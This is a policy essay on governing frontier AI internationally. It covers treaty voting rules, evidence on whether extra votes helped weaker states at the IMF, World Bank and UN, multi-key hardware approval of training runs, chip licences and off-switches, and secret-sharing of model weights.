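States need little protection on routine matters, because none of them loses much if outvoted on a test method. They need more on funding decisions, because the states that pay can stop paying. Petróczy cites a model by Blomberg and Broz (2007) in which rich countries give the IMF more when their votes rise with their contributions. The GEF's double count gives contributors that influence without letting them decide alone.

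For training runs, the table uses the Seabed Authority's wording. If the US applied for a run and China objected, the leading side would be split one to one, and the excluded states would decide. With the Montreal wording, the US and China could each block all of the other's runs. That would suit a treaty meant to halt frontier AI, but under a treaty meant to allow some of it, each could demand concessions for letting the other's runs proceed. The Seabed wording also works if the US and China collude, since they would still need nine of the 16 constituencies. But they might win over nine directors quite easily if many of those directors' governments relied on them for access, and the excluded states would then have less power.

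The emergency pause is designed to be easy to start and hard to prolong. If each of the 16 constituencies could join one pause a year, together they could impose four, or 120 days in total. A leading state might reasonably refuse to accept four months of delay on a single run, so the treaty could allow only one pause per run. A 30-day delay is half as long as the one the Europeans had at Intelsat, but it would interrupt a run that had already started, when every idle day is expensive.

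Changing the voting rules needs the highest threshold, because otherwise whoever wins a simple majority once could abolish everyone else's veto. But the first rules may then last far longer than intended. The GEF amends its founding text only by consensus. Under that rule, a single state that liked an AI treaty's original distribution of votes could keep it in place, even after the world's compute had moved elsewhere.

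## Whether more votes for weaker states have changed decisions

To learn whether extra votes have helped weaker states in practice, which power indices can't show, researchers can study reforms that moved votes or added seats, and boards on which countries take turns holding seats.

Giving weaker states more influence in an institution could bring them more money, change the rules it adopts, or stop a powerful state from doing what it wants. There is fairly good evidence that a seat brings its holder money. The evidence on rules is mostly anecdotal. The best-known case of weaker states refusing to approve a powerful state's plans, before the Iraq war of 2003, is discouraging because the United States invaded anyway.

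### Reforms at the IMF and the World Bank

The IMF's 2010 quota reform, in force since January 2016, shifted votes towards fast-growing economies. *Quota Reform* (IMF, 2016) puts the shift at more than 6% of quota shares. Adding up the voting shares in *Voting Share Reform at the IMF* (Weisbrot and Johnston, 2016) shows that much of this shift was between developing countries.

| Share of IMF votes (%) | Before | After | Change |
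|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.73 | 16.73 | 0 |
| Other OECD members | 46.82 | 46.36 | −0.46 |
| China | 3.81 | 6.16 | +2.35 |
| Brazil, India and Russia | 6.44 | 7.55 | +1.11 |
| All other countries | 26.21 | 23.20 | −3.01 |

China, Brazil, India and Russia gained about 3.5 points. The OECD countries gave up less than half a point of that, and the other developing countries gave up the rest.

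Weisbrot and Johnston expected the reform to have almost no effect on the Fund's decisions. They wrote three months after it took effect, so this was a forecast rather than a test, but their reasons are good. The US and its allies kept a comfortable majority, and the other members weren't using the votes they had. Countries outside the OECD together held 36.5% of the votes before the reform, already enough to block any decision that required a 70% majority.

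It is hard to tell whether lending or loan conditions changed after the reform. It applied to all members at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and most countries' shares moved by a fraction of a percentage point. Weisbrot and Johnston cite a review of 41 countries with IMF agreements during the 2009 recession. In 31 of them, the agreements included budget or monetary policies that would make a downturn worse. A similar count for a later recession would show whether such policies had become less common, but not whether the new votes caused any change.

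The World Bank moved more votes to developing countries. *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) reports that members agreed between 2008 and 2010 to raise developing and transition countries' portion of the votes from 42.6% to 47.19%. This category is broad enough to include South Korea and Singapore. Some of these countries then didn't buy the shares they had been offered, often because their parliaments didn't approve the money, and the group's portion of the votes fell to 46.9%. A further reform in 2018 raised it to 47.4%. An AI treaty should therefore give poor states their votes without requiring them to pay.

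Vestergaard and Wade interviewed more than a dozen directors and Bank staff. The board rarely votes, but the interviewees stressed that everyone knows the voting shares and that these shape negotiations. This is some evidence that the shares matter even without a formal vote, but the interviews can't show which loans or policies would have changed under different shares.

### Extra seats for Africa

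The seat that the IMF added for sub-Saharan Africa in 2024 gave the region's countries no more votes. It only split their existing votes among more directors. Two years is also too short to see an effect on lending, especially since African countries' debts and needs change from year to year for other reasons.

The World Bank's experience is longer and not very encouraging. It agreed to add a third African seat in 2010 so that each director would represent fewer states. According to Vestergaard and Wade, three countries took the new seat for themselves, and the other two directors remained overloaded. The IMF came to see this as an example of how not to add a seat. The suggested limit of 12 members per constituency on the AI board would prevent such overloading.

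Some directors also keep quiet when they have the chance to speak. One director from a large developing country told Vestergaard and Wade that he often criticises the Bank for being too American. He said African directors thank him afterwards but don't dare say it themselves because their countries depend on the Bank's goodwill. Even a Western director got into trouble at home for publicly proposing a double majority of shares and countries, with the authorities there wanting to know why the director was upsetting the Americans.

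### Reforms that have stalled

The World Bank reviews its voting shares every five years. In 2016, its members agreed on a formula based 80% on economic size and 20% on contributions to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. By that formula, 45 of the 189 members have too few shares. Yet the latest review ended in April 2026 without moving any votes. The Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) explains that there wasn't enough support to issue new shares, which takes 75% of the votes, or to increase the basic votes that every member gets, which takes 85%. A proposal for a fourth sub-Saharan seat also failed.

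Low-income countries, which hold 2% of the votes, got a working group instead. After a successful trial, directors who represent 20 or more countries will each keep an extra research analyst. The analyst may help them more than a tiny increase in votes would, but doesn't let them block anything.

The World Bank's founding treaty makes the problem worse, because it lets every member buy enough of any new shares to keep its percentage. Vestergaard and Wade regard this right as a veto over any dilution of a member's share and want to abolish it. They write that the US doesn't want China to gain votes, Japan doesn't want China to overtake it, and Britain and France would lose their guaranteed single-country seats if shares followed economic size. One director from a rich country asked, "Since when do the customers control a bank?"

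The IMF's last increase in quotas, by 50% in December 2023, left voting shares unchanged (Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*). Even this increase has been hard to complete, because it needs consent from members with 85% of the quotas. In April 2026 the US Congress had still not approved it (Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026)), and in May the Fund extended the deadline to 15 November (IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026)). In September the finance ministers of the BRICS countries, a group that includes China, India and Brazil, asked again for a stronger voice at both institutions (Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026)).

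A formula for dividing votes is therefore of little use if the states that would lose voting share have to approve each adjustment. An AI treaty could make the new shares take effect automatically on a fixed date, unless a large majority voted to stop them.

### The larger Security Council

The UN Security Council added four elected members in 1965, growing from 11 members to 15. The number of votes needed to pass a resolution rose from 7 to 9, and the five permanent members kept their vetoes.

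Adding four elected seats to the Council barely changed the balance of power, as measured by the *Shapley-Shubik index*. The index considers every order in which members could join a coalition one at a time. A member's power is the share of those orders in which its joining makes the coalition a winning one. In today's Council, each permanent member has 19.6% of the power and each elected member has less than 0.2%. The six elected members of the old Council had 1.3% in total, and today's ten have 1.9%, an increase of 0.6 percentage points.

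The enlargement did make it easier for elected members to block a resolution. Before 1965, five of the six had to withhold their support, whereas now seven of the ten are enough. But they still can't pass anything that a permanent member vetoes, including a resolution against that member.

Simply comparing Security Council resolutions from before and after its enlargement in 1965 would be misleading, because dozens of former colonies had just joined the UN and brought new issues with them. In 1966 the larger Council imposed its first mandatory sanctions, on the white-minority government of Southern Rhodesia. African states had pressed hard for action, but Britain, the permanent member most involved, asked for the sanctions itself.

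### What a temporary seat is worth

Rotating Security Council seats provide better evidence than reforms, because researchers can compare the same country in years with and without a seat. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth*, made this comparison for US aid to developing countries between 1946 and 2001, using 5,425 observations that each cover one country in one year. They found that a country received 59% more American aid while it was on the Council. For a country receiving the sample average of $26 million a year, in 1996 prices, that is an extra $16 million.

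The gain in aid depended on how much the Council mattered at the time. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned the Council. Members got no extra aid in the third of years with the fewest articles, and almost 170% more in the third with the most. Countries start to campaign for seats years in advance, so they can't plan to serve during a crisis.

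The timing also suggests that the seat caused the increase in aid. Aid was normal in the year before a country's election to the Council, rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of the term and then fell back almost at once. If the Council had merely drawn attention to the country's poverty, or if the country had been gaining influence anyway, the increase should have lasted longer.

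The average effects are uncertain. The 59% figure is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. Kuziemko and Werker also report an 8% increase in aid from UN agencies, but the margin of error is so large that the true effect could be zero. The results are stronger for busy years, when UN aid rose by 53% and American aid by 170%, although the American increase falls to about 110% once they account for national income. The UN increase came mainly from UNICEF, the children's agency, which the US has long had a lot of control over.

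Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found similar favours at the World Bank and the IMF. In *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009), which covers 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, temporary Council members received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. *Global Horse Trading* (2009), which covers 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, found that temporary members were also more likely to have an IMF programme. That alone is ambiguous, since a government might join one because it is in trouble. But in *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), a study of 314 loan arrangements, Council members had about 30% fewer conditions. The Security Council doesn't run either lender, so the most likely explanation is that the lenders' large shareholders wanted Council members' votes.

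*Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* (Kaja and Werker, 2010) examines seats on the World Bank's board, which approves its loans. Developing countries on the board received about twice as much from the Bank's main lending arm as they would have otherwise, or some $60 million more. Board membership had no significant effect on lending from the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. An earlier version, *Corporate Misgovernance at the World Bank*, attributes the gain more to boardroom culture than to voting power. The main weakness is that countries don't get board seats at random. A government that is becoming more active at the Bank might seek both a seat and a loan.

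### Influence or payment

These findings show that a seat is worth something to the country that holds it, which is an argument for giving excluded states more seats. But the gain may be payment for giving up the influence that the seat was supposed to provide. If the US pays a Security Council member to vote its way, for example, the member's people may get a clinic while the states it represents lose a vote.

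The World Bank money looks different, since a director who helps get a loan for their own country is using the seat's influence. But the loan does little for the other countries in the director's constituency. Neither kind of gain shows that a board has become more willing to oppose its strongest member.

Kuziemko and Werker measure aid, not how countries voted, so some of the money may have gone to governments that would have supported the US anyway. Their results fit bribery better than the alternatives, but they can't show how many resolutions would have failed without it.

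Money can also help a country win the seat. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more aid are more likely to be elected to the Council. On an AI board, a rich state without frontier AI could win a constituency's seat the same way, then bargain mainly for itself.

If an AI board worked like the Security Council, the leading states would probably give its members better access to frontier models shortly before important votes. This would cost them less than aid and be harder for others to see. Such favours would be more expensive if every member had a right to the best terms that any member receives. The treaty could also require the leading states to publish each country's access and AI-related aid every quarter, so that the other directors could look for sudden increases.

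### Boards with equal representation

The Global Fund, the executive committee of the Montreal Protocol's fund, and the board of the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, all give donors and recipients equal numbers of seats. These funds seem like an obvious test, because if seats matter, they should spend money differently from funds that donors control.

Equal board seats may well change a fund's decisions, but a simple comparison between funds can't prove it. Replacing a chemical in a refrigerator factory is a narrower task, with a more easily measured result, than treating malaria or protecting a coast from floods. Donors may also have accepted an equal board for the Montreal fund because they already agreed on what it should buy. A better test would be to follow one fund before and after its board changed, or to compare how several funds handled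 similar proposals.

A board with equal representation also can't force a donor to pay. President Obama pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, and his government had paid $1 billion by the time he left office in 2017. President Trump then stopped the payments. Developing countries held half of the board's 24 seats but couldn't make the United States pay the rest. The same could easily happen to a fund that shared the profits from AI if the leading states had to approve the money every year.

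Forethought describes a survey of staff at international organisations about what makes those organisations legitimate and effective. The staff thought that consensus rules made organisations worse at solving problems. That is useful to a designer worried about deadlock, but surveys of opinion don't show whether giving weaker states more votes has changed decisions.

### Why alternatives may matter more than votes

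Lipscy's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015) examines when institutions redistribute power among their members. Lipscy compares institutions to firms. If members can easily get the same service elsewhere, an institution has to adjust as power shifts, or dissatisfied members will stop using it. If there is no good alternative, the states that benefit from the old rules can refuse to change them.

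The IMF and the World Bank have the same members and very similar rules but face different amounts of competition, which makes them a good pair for testing its effect. A country that wants to build a road can go to a regional development bank or another government instead of the World Bank, but few lenders other than the IMF can rescue a country in a currency crisis. Lipscy found that bargaining over power in the two institutions had diverged sharply, in line with the amount of competition each faced. The comparison covers only two institutions, so some other difference between them could have contributed.

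The World Bank added its third African seat 14 years before the IMF, which fits the theory, but more recent events fit it less well. China and its partners have set up two new development banks since 2014, and 57 countries, including Britain and Germany, joined one of them, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, as founding members. This competition should have put pressure on the World Bank, yet neither of its last two reviews moved any votes. After the 2018 reform, China had 5.71% of the votes there, slightly less than the 6.16% it had at the IMF. Competition may not be enough when the state that would gain votes is the leading power's main rival.

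Alternatives to an institution can also help states that never win more votes in it. Weisbrot and Johnston argue that the IMF lost most of its influence over middle-income countries because they built up foreign currency reserves and could borrow from China. They no longer had to accept the IMF's conditions, so its voting shares mattered less to them.

A closed AI arrangement would deliberately remove most of these alternatives. If Lipscy is right, excluded states should expect any later voting reform to be slow and small, and should secure the vote shares they need before they sign. They should also insist on the right to buy AI services from any leading state and to change suppliers without a penalty. If two suppliers compete, this right would keep some pressure on both, though less than the possibility of building a rival system would.

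### Whether boards have changed rules or stopped anyone

The best example of success on rules is the World Trade Organization. Weisbrot and Johnston credit developing countries there with several victories on issues such as drug patents and access to medicines, even though rich countries had written most of the rules. They attribute this to poorer countries forming blocs and fighting for their interests, which those countries hadn't done to the same extent at the IMF. That is plausible, but Weisbrot and Johnston may underrate the voting rule. The WTO decides by consensus, so a bloc can stop a decision, which gives countries more reason to organise.

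A recent case at the World Bank went partly the other way. In June 2026 its board dropped the goal of spending 45% of its money on projects that help with climate change, but extended the rest of its climate plan (World Resources Institute, *World Bank Extends Climate Change Action Plan*, 2026). The Trump administration had been pressing the Bank to give up the goal (BusinessWorld, *World Bank to abandon goal to devote 45% of lending resources*, 2026). In April, Britain had asked to keep it and Brazil had supported extending the plan (Bretton Woods Project, 2026). With about 16% of the votes, the US couldn't have made the decision alone. American pressure may have swayed a reluctant board, but the decision doesn't prove it, because other members may have disliked the goal too.

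The clearest attempt to restrain a powerful state was at the Security Council in early 2003. The US wanted a resolution authorising war with Iraq and reportedly offered elected members "promises of rich rewards" for their support. It couldn't get the votes, and France was also threatening a veto. The elected members withheld approval despite heavy pressure, showing more independence than the aid figures alone would suggest. But the US didn't need their approval to send its army, and it invaded anyway.

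### From loans to military technology

The studies of loans and aid are a poor guide to whether excluded states would get access to the best AI systems. A loan to Kenya costs the World Bank's large shareholders little, and Kenya can't use it against them. A model that finds weaknesses in software could help its user attack an American or Chinese network. The leading states would be much less willing to trade such a model for votes, and would probably offer aid, debt relief or civilian AI services instead.

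The findings about paying for votes probably apply better to an AI board, because the Security Council deals with war and the extra aid was concentrated in its busiest years. An AI board would face the same pressure at the most important moments, such as before a training run that could give one state a decisive lead.

The aid figures allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to buy a majority on an AI board. A 170% increase on the average of $26 million adds about $45 million a year. On the board with 16 constituencies, two leading states acting together would need nine directors to approve a run. At $45 million each, nine directors would cost about $400 million in 1996 prices, or some $850 million today, which is about an eighth of the projected $6.6 billion cost of one leading training run in 2028.

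Buying votes would cost more if directors had to follow a recorded majority vote of their constituencies on every large run. Most groups have 11 or 12 states, so the leading states would have to pay six or seven governments to win one director, raising the total to $5–6 billion. These figures are rough, since a government that feared for its security might refuse any price and a very poor one might accept much less. Requiring these votes would also slow the board down, but it still seems worthwhile for the largest runs, which take months to prepare.

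None of this would help if the leading state could act without the board's approval, as the US did in 2003 when it invaded Iraq without Security Council authorization. A training run is even easier to start than a war, because it can take place entirely on the leading state's own territory.

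## Requiring several states' approval to train and run models

Several researchers have proposed chips that wouldn't work without other states' permission, to stop a leading state from starting a training run without the board's approval. Under *multi-key approval*, an action can go ahead only after a set number of parties have signed it cryptographically. If the chips in American data centres needed signatures from four of five states before a large training run, the US government couldn't start one just by ordering a company to do it.

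The idea relies on digital signatures. Each state has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may know. A signature made with the private key is valid for only one message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A chip therefore needs to store only the public keys, which nobody can use to forge an approval.

### How the chips would enforce approval

The most detailed design comes from three linked reports. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a *guarantee processor*, a smaller processor that handles everything going into and out of the AI chip. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys inside and can also permanently disable the AI chip.

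With this equipment, multi-key approval could work as follows:

1. The states agree on a set of rules, for example that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP without signatures from four of five named states. The manufacturer loads the rules and the five public keys into every guarantee processor.
2. A developer that wants to train a larger model submits a request stating how much compute it will use, on which chips and by what date. The states examine the request and the safety tests, and those that agree sign it.
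3. The developer loads the signed request onto the chips. Each guarantee processor checks the signatures, discards duplicates and any from unknown signers, and counts the rest.
4. If at least four remain, the run can start. The guarantee processors measure the calculation as it proceeds and halt the run at the approved amount.
5. To change the rules, the states sign an update to the guarantee processors' software. Without enough signatures, the update won't install.

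Measuring how much computation a run uses is harder than counting signatures, because a large run is split across many thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each guarantee processor attach a log to the data it sends, listing how much computation each chip contributed. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If chip A received only the running total of 3,000, it would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. The log shows that those 2,000 are already included, so the total stays at 3,000.

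A developer could also try to disguise one large run as several small ones by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as new data. Petrie and Aarne propose that auditors check incoming data, or that the chips accept it only after a delay. With a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP through successive runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would take at least 30 months.

*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) notes that a licence has to set its limit in units the hardware can meter, such as FLOP or running time. The hardware can't measure intentions, so a search for weaknesses in software registers the same way on a chip whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. The signing states can therefore limit how large a model gets and which chips run it, but they can't make sure that a leading state uses an approved model peacefully.

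They also have to trust the guarantee processor, which a company in a leading state would probably make. Aarne and Petrie, in the third report, suggest using two processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. States outside both blocs could then trust it as long as the blocs didn't collude. Those states have reason to fear collusion, so they should also send their own inspectors to the factories. If inspectors took apart one device in every 1,000, chosen at random, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, and a 99% chance if there were 5,000.

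### Three powers that keys can give

| Power | What happens without enough signatures | How a state could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a large training run | That run can't start, but other work continues | Demanding favours for approving a sound run |
| Renewing a chip's operating licence | The chip stops when its licence runs out | Cutting off a country's AI services |
| Changing the rules | The old rules stay in force | Blocking a change that everyone else needs |

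The power to approve training runs is the narrowest and probably the easiest for a leading state to accept. A refusal stops one project but leaves the state's existing models running.

The power to renew licences is much stronger. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design, not yet built, that spreads thousands of small circuits across each chip. Each circuit generates a random number, which the signers use to produce a licence that works only once. The licence adds to the circuit's allowance, every operation subtracts from it, and the circuit stops when the allowance reaches zero. Ten thousand such circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100.

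The design uses expiring licences instead of a command to stop, because a chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. An owner who blocks messages would also block the new licence that the chip needs every week to keep running.

The number of states that must sign a chip's licence determines whom the licence protects. If any one of five states can renew it, the chip stops only when all five refuse, but if all five must sign, any one of them can stop the chip. Excluded states would want the first arrangement for chips on their own territory, so that no leading state could switch those chips off alone, and something closer to the second for chips in the leading states. The treaty could require a different number of signatures for each group of chips.

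Petrie and colleagues also describe baseline rules that would let small groups of chips, and any model the states had permanently approved, keep running without a licence. An excluded state with such a model on its own chips could keep using it even if every signer turned against that state. That would be a strong protection against a cut-off, but the signers couldn't withdraw a model that later turned out to be dangerous, and flaws in the baseline rules would be very hard to fix.

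The power to change the rules is the most far-reaching, because an update can change who signs and how many signatures are needed. States that can pass an update can therefore abolish the other two powers. Replacing the whole rule set should require at least as many signatures as any other action, but adjusting a number within a fixed range might require fewer.

The chips can also apply more complicated rules than a simple count. For the 24-seat board, they could require signatures from nine of the 16 constituencies and at least one of the two leading states. As with the IMF's special majorities, abstaining would have the same effect as refusing, so a government that is in chaos or has lost its key would count as opposed.

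### The kill switches in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's plan puts half of the project's compute in the US and half in the other founding states, and gives the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches. Forethought wants these to guard against the US defecting, for example by seizing the data centres once the project has built AGI.

The plan doesn't describe how the switches would work, though the design would greatly affect how hard they were to bypass. If they sent a command to a data centre in Texas, the US could disconnect them just before it seized the building. If the chips needed a new licence from all nine founders every few days, the US would have to get around the chips' own defences to keep using them.

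Nine separate switches also make accidents and blackmail more likely. If each founder had an independent 1% chance per year of using its switch without good reason, the chance of at least one unjustified shutdown would be about 9% a year.

Since the US might reject the shared switches, Forethought mentions a milder variant, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only that fraction if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. This would punish the US without stopping it. If ownership followed the plan's equity shares, the other eight founders would together own 15% of the chips. If they destroyed all of these, and the project's compute normally doubled every year, the US would lose about three months of growth. If they owned everything outside the US, or half of the chips, it would lose a year. They would also be destroying their own investment, so the US might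 not believe the threat.

Neither version would help if the US had already copied the model weights to other chips, so the plan also splits the weights among the founders.

### How many signatures to require

Suppose five states hold keys. Each wrongly refuses a sound request 10% of the time, perhaps out of excessive caution or to extract a concession, and a leading state can press each into approving a bad request 20% of the time. If the five decide independently, the chance that a request gets at least *k* signatures is the sum, for every *i* from *k* to 5, of

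C(5, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁻ⁱ

C(5, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* states out of five, and *p* is the chance that a given state signs, which is 0.9 for a sound request and 0.2 for a bad one.

| Signatures required | Sound requests that pass | Bad requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 59% | 0.03% |
| Four | 92% | 0.7% |
| Three | 99% | 5.8% |

Requiring four signatures seems best for training runs. A third of all sound requests fail under a unanimity rule but pass with four signatures, and fewer than one bad request in 100 passes with four.

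Licences are different because they must be renewed repeatedly. With renewal every three months, a compliant chip would stay licensed for a full year only 12% of the time if all five states had to sign each renewal, 71% if four had to and 97% if three had to. Requiring three signatures is therefore more sensible for ordinary renewals.

Resubmitting a bad request also makes it more likely to be approved eventually. If a leading state could resubmit a rejected request every month, and the signers decided afresh each time, its chance of approval within a year would be about 8% with four signatures required and 51% with three. The treaty should require a much longer wait before a state can resubmit an unchanged request.

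But the biggest problem with these figures is the assumption that the states decide independently. Three allies that rely on the same leading state for their defence would probably give in to the same pressure at the same time. If one of the allies is the applicant, it will certainly sign its own request, and the other two allies may follow out of loyalty. The next table gives the share of bad requests that pass in each case, with the two states outside this group still deciding independently.

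| Signatures required | All five independent | Three allies always decide together | Applicant and two loyal allies hold keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.03% | 0.8% | 4% |
| Four | 0.7% | 7.2% | 36% |
| Three | 5.8% | 20% | 100% |

If the applicant can count on three signatures, it can get any request approved under the lowest threshold, and it succeeds more than a third of the time under the middle one. Barring the applicant from signing its own requests helps, but choosing signers with different patrons matters at least as much.

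If *n* states each hold one key and *k* must sign, a bloc can force an approval with *k* keys and prevent one with *n* − *k* + 1. An appendix by Aarne and Petrie gives the second number as *n* − *k*, which is one too low. With five keys and three signatures required, no bloc should hold more than two keys. To stop a bloc with three keys from either forcing or preventing an approval, the treaty would need at least seven keys, with four signatures required.

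Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough keys to block changes on their own. They suggest smaller states could share a key and act as one approver. A shared key with a veto would give excluded states more power than most board seats would, as long as the group's members didn't all depend on the same leading state.

### Checking compliance or enforcing the rules

The guarantee processors could produce reliable records of what the chips have done, without blocking anything, and governments would decide how to respond. Aarne and Petrie compare an agreement based on this kind of verification with one in which the chips enforce the rules.

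Under verification, the first state to defect gains little if its rival notices quickly, because the rival's chips are unrestricted too. But the agreement could then collapse within days, with both sides turning all their chips to dangerous work at once.

Enforced rules prevent this sudden collapse because no state can rewrite them alone. A state with its own chip factories can still leave gradually by making chips without the device, but the others would have time to react. The rules also give weaker states a promise that lasts longer than the government that made it.

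Aarne and Petrie warn, however, that one state might secretly free a very large number of its own chips from the rules. If any change to the rules required its signature, it could then stop the other states from loosening them and remain the only one not bound. If the rules had to be renewed regularly, it could do even more damage by refusing to sign the renewal, which would shut down its rivals' chips completely.

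They propose that each version of the rules expire after perhaps three months, and that a majority of signers be able to extend it if they can't agree on a new one. No single state could then shut the system down, though it could still block looser rules. But a few states could abuse extensions by agreeing to stricter rules in public, secretly signing an extension of the old ones, and using it in some of their data centres. Requiring many signatures for an extension makes this harder, as does having the chips report which version of the rules they are running.

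They conclude that verification would probably be more stable, if it is enough to deal with the risks. This follows from their model of when a state would gain by defecting, which covers only two powerful rivals. If the US broke a promise to Kenya, a perfect record of the breach would help Kenya complain, but enforced rules could prevent the breach.

Excluded states should therefore prefer enforced rules that can be suspended in an emergency without the suspected cheat's approval. For example, four of five signers could suspend the restrictions on their own chips if inspectors found that the fifth had escaped them. This would restore the balance between the leading states, but it would leave the excluded states no better off than before the agreement, and a false accusation could set off the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

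### Missiles with two keys

States have shared control of a dangerous technology before. From 1958 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 American-made Thor missiles that could reach the Soviet Union. British crews operated the missiles, while American officers controlled the nuclear warheads. A launch needed both a British officer's key, which started the launch, and an American officer's key, which armed the warhead.

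Britain's key gave it a real veto over those 60 missiles. But Britain couldn't stop the US from fighting a nuclear war with its other weapons, of which it had more than 20,000 by 1961, and such a war would probably have reached Britain anyway. Britain also couldn't make the US arm a missile that Britain wanted to fire. By 1963 the US had long-range missiles at home and no longer needed the Thors, and Britain retired them, which ended its veto without any breach of the agreement.

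Keys for AI chips would have the same weakness, because they restrict only the chips that contain them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. If every new chip had a guarantee processor and the world's compute doubled every year, chips without one would provide only an eighth of that compute after three years. But those chips could still do any training run they can do today, and better algorithms would let them do more each year. The rules would have to cover them too, by requiring that they be inspected or retired.

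Britain also had an advantage that most signers of AI requests would lack, because the missiles stood on British soil and had British crews. A foreign government with a key to chips in Texas has no one in the building unless the treaty puts someone there, so its veto depends entirely on the enclosure around each chip. The US can override the veto if it can open the enclosure without destroying the chip and doesn't mind being caught.

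### What exists so far

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce limits on AI chips. It rates each as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative", based on published research. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint cryptographic control of training runs | Speculative |
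| Measuring calculation on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Remote licence checks | Near-term with today's commercial security; requires R&D to resist a hostile state |
| Physical inspection and export controls | Currently deployable |

Joint control had no prototype. Ansari lists several open questions, including who looks after the keys, how to choose the signers and what happens when a signer doesn't respond. A treaty would have to settle most of these. The cryptography is more familiar, since consumer devices already reject software updates that lack the manufacturer's signature. The hard engineering problems are measuring computation across a huge cluster and building an enclosure that can withstand the host country's government.

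Research published since then has taken other approaches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to check the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without rivals having to trust each other's processors. This could help verify compliance but wouldn't stop a run. *Resourced Authority*, from August, offers a mathematical model of licensing and a sketch of the hardware, but not a working device.

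Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip measurement, and that it would take about 4 more years to spread widely enough. Petrie and Aarne expect new chips with built-in guarantee processors to displace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work, or between 2030 and the end of 2034 if they started now. AI may shorten the design work, but factories would still have to make the chips and data centres would have to install them. An arrangement that began in 2027 would have to restrain the leading states by other means for years.

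Less ambitious devices could be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne think that seals, locks and cameras could make existing data centres tamper-evident within one to three years, and that a modified network card could serve as a guarantee processor. Evidence of tampering is enough for verification, but enforcing rules requires a device that disables the chip before anyone can get around it.

A major research effort would cost an estimated $10 million to $100 million. Even the higher figure is about 1.5% of the projected price of one leading training run in 2028, so a few mid-sized states could pay for it without the US or China. They would still need American consent to install the result in American data centres, but they would have a tested design to propose, and the leading states could no longer argue that none exists.

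Excluded states should also watch whose chips get the devices first. Petrie and colleagues sketch a path in which US export controls first require better security in certain foreign data centres, and governments agree on international oversight later. This is commercially realistic, but it would reverse the purpose of the check, because the US could gain the power to switch off chips in India or Brazil years before any American chip needed a foreign signature. Ansari expects many states to find this concentration of power unacceptable. States that import chips could insist that any licence on their chips be renewable by several states independently, and that the leading states install the same devices in their own data centres by the same date.

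## Dividing model weights and data centres among states

Chips that need several states' signatures are years away, but the mathematics for dividing control of model weights already exists. Each state would hold one part of the key to a frontier model, and the data centres would be spread across several countries. A state that broke the agreement would lose access to the parts of the key and the data centres that the others held.

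### How to split a key

*Secret sharing* splits a secret number into parts. Anyone who has a set number of these parts can rebuild the secret, but fewer parts reveal nothing about it. Forethought suggests using cryptographer Adi Shamir's version for the weights of its proposed international project.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three states should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random number, say 3, and uses it as the slope of the line 7 + 3*x*. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Each state receives the height of the line at one point:

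- State A, at *x* = 1, gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- State B, at *x* = 2, gets 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2.
- State C, at *x* = 3, gets 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5.

Any two points determine the line. From A to B, its height goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. The secret is the line's height at *x* = 0, one step back from A, which is 10 − 3 = 7. On its own, A knows that the line has height 10 at *x* = 1. A secret of 0 would fit a slope of 10, a secret of 4 would fit a slope of 6, and each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, A has learned nothing about the secret. To require three states instead of two, the dealer would use a parabola.

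The states can also replace their parts without changing the secret. If they add the line 4*x*, the parts become 3, 10 and 6, but the new line still starts at 7. A spy who combined A's old part with B's new one would get 10, the wrong answer. Regular replacement stops a spy from recovering the secret by collecting parts over several years, provided the states delete the old ones.

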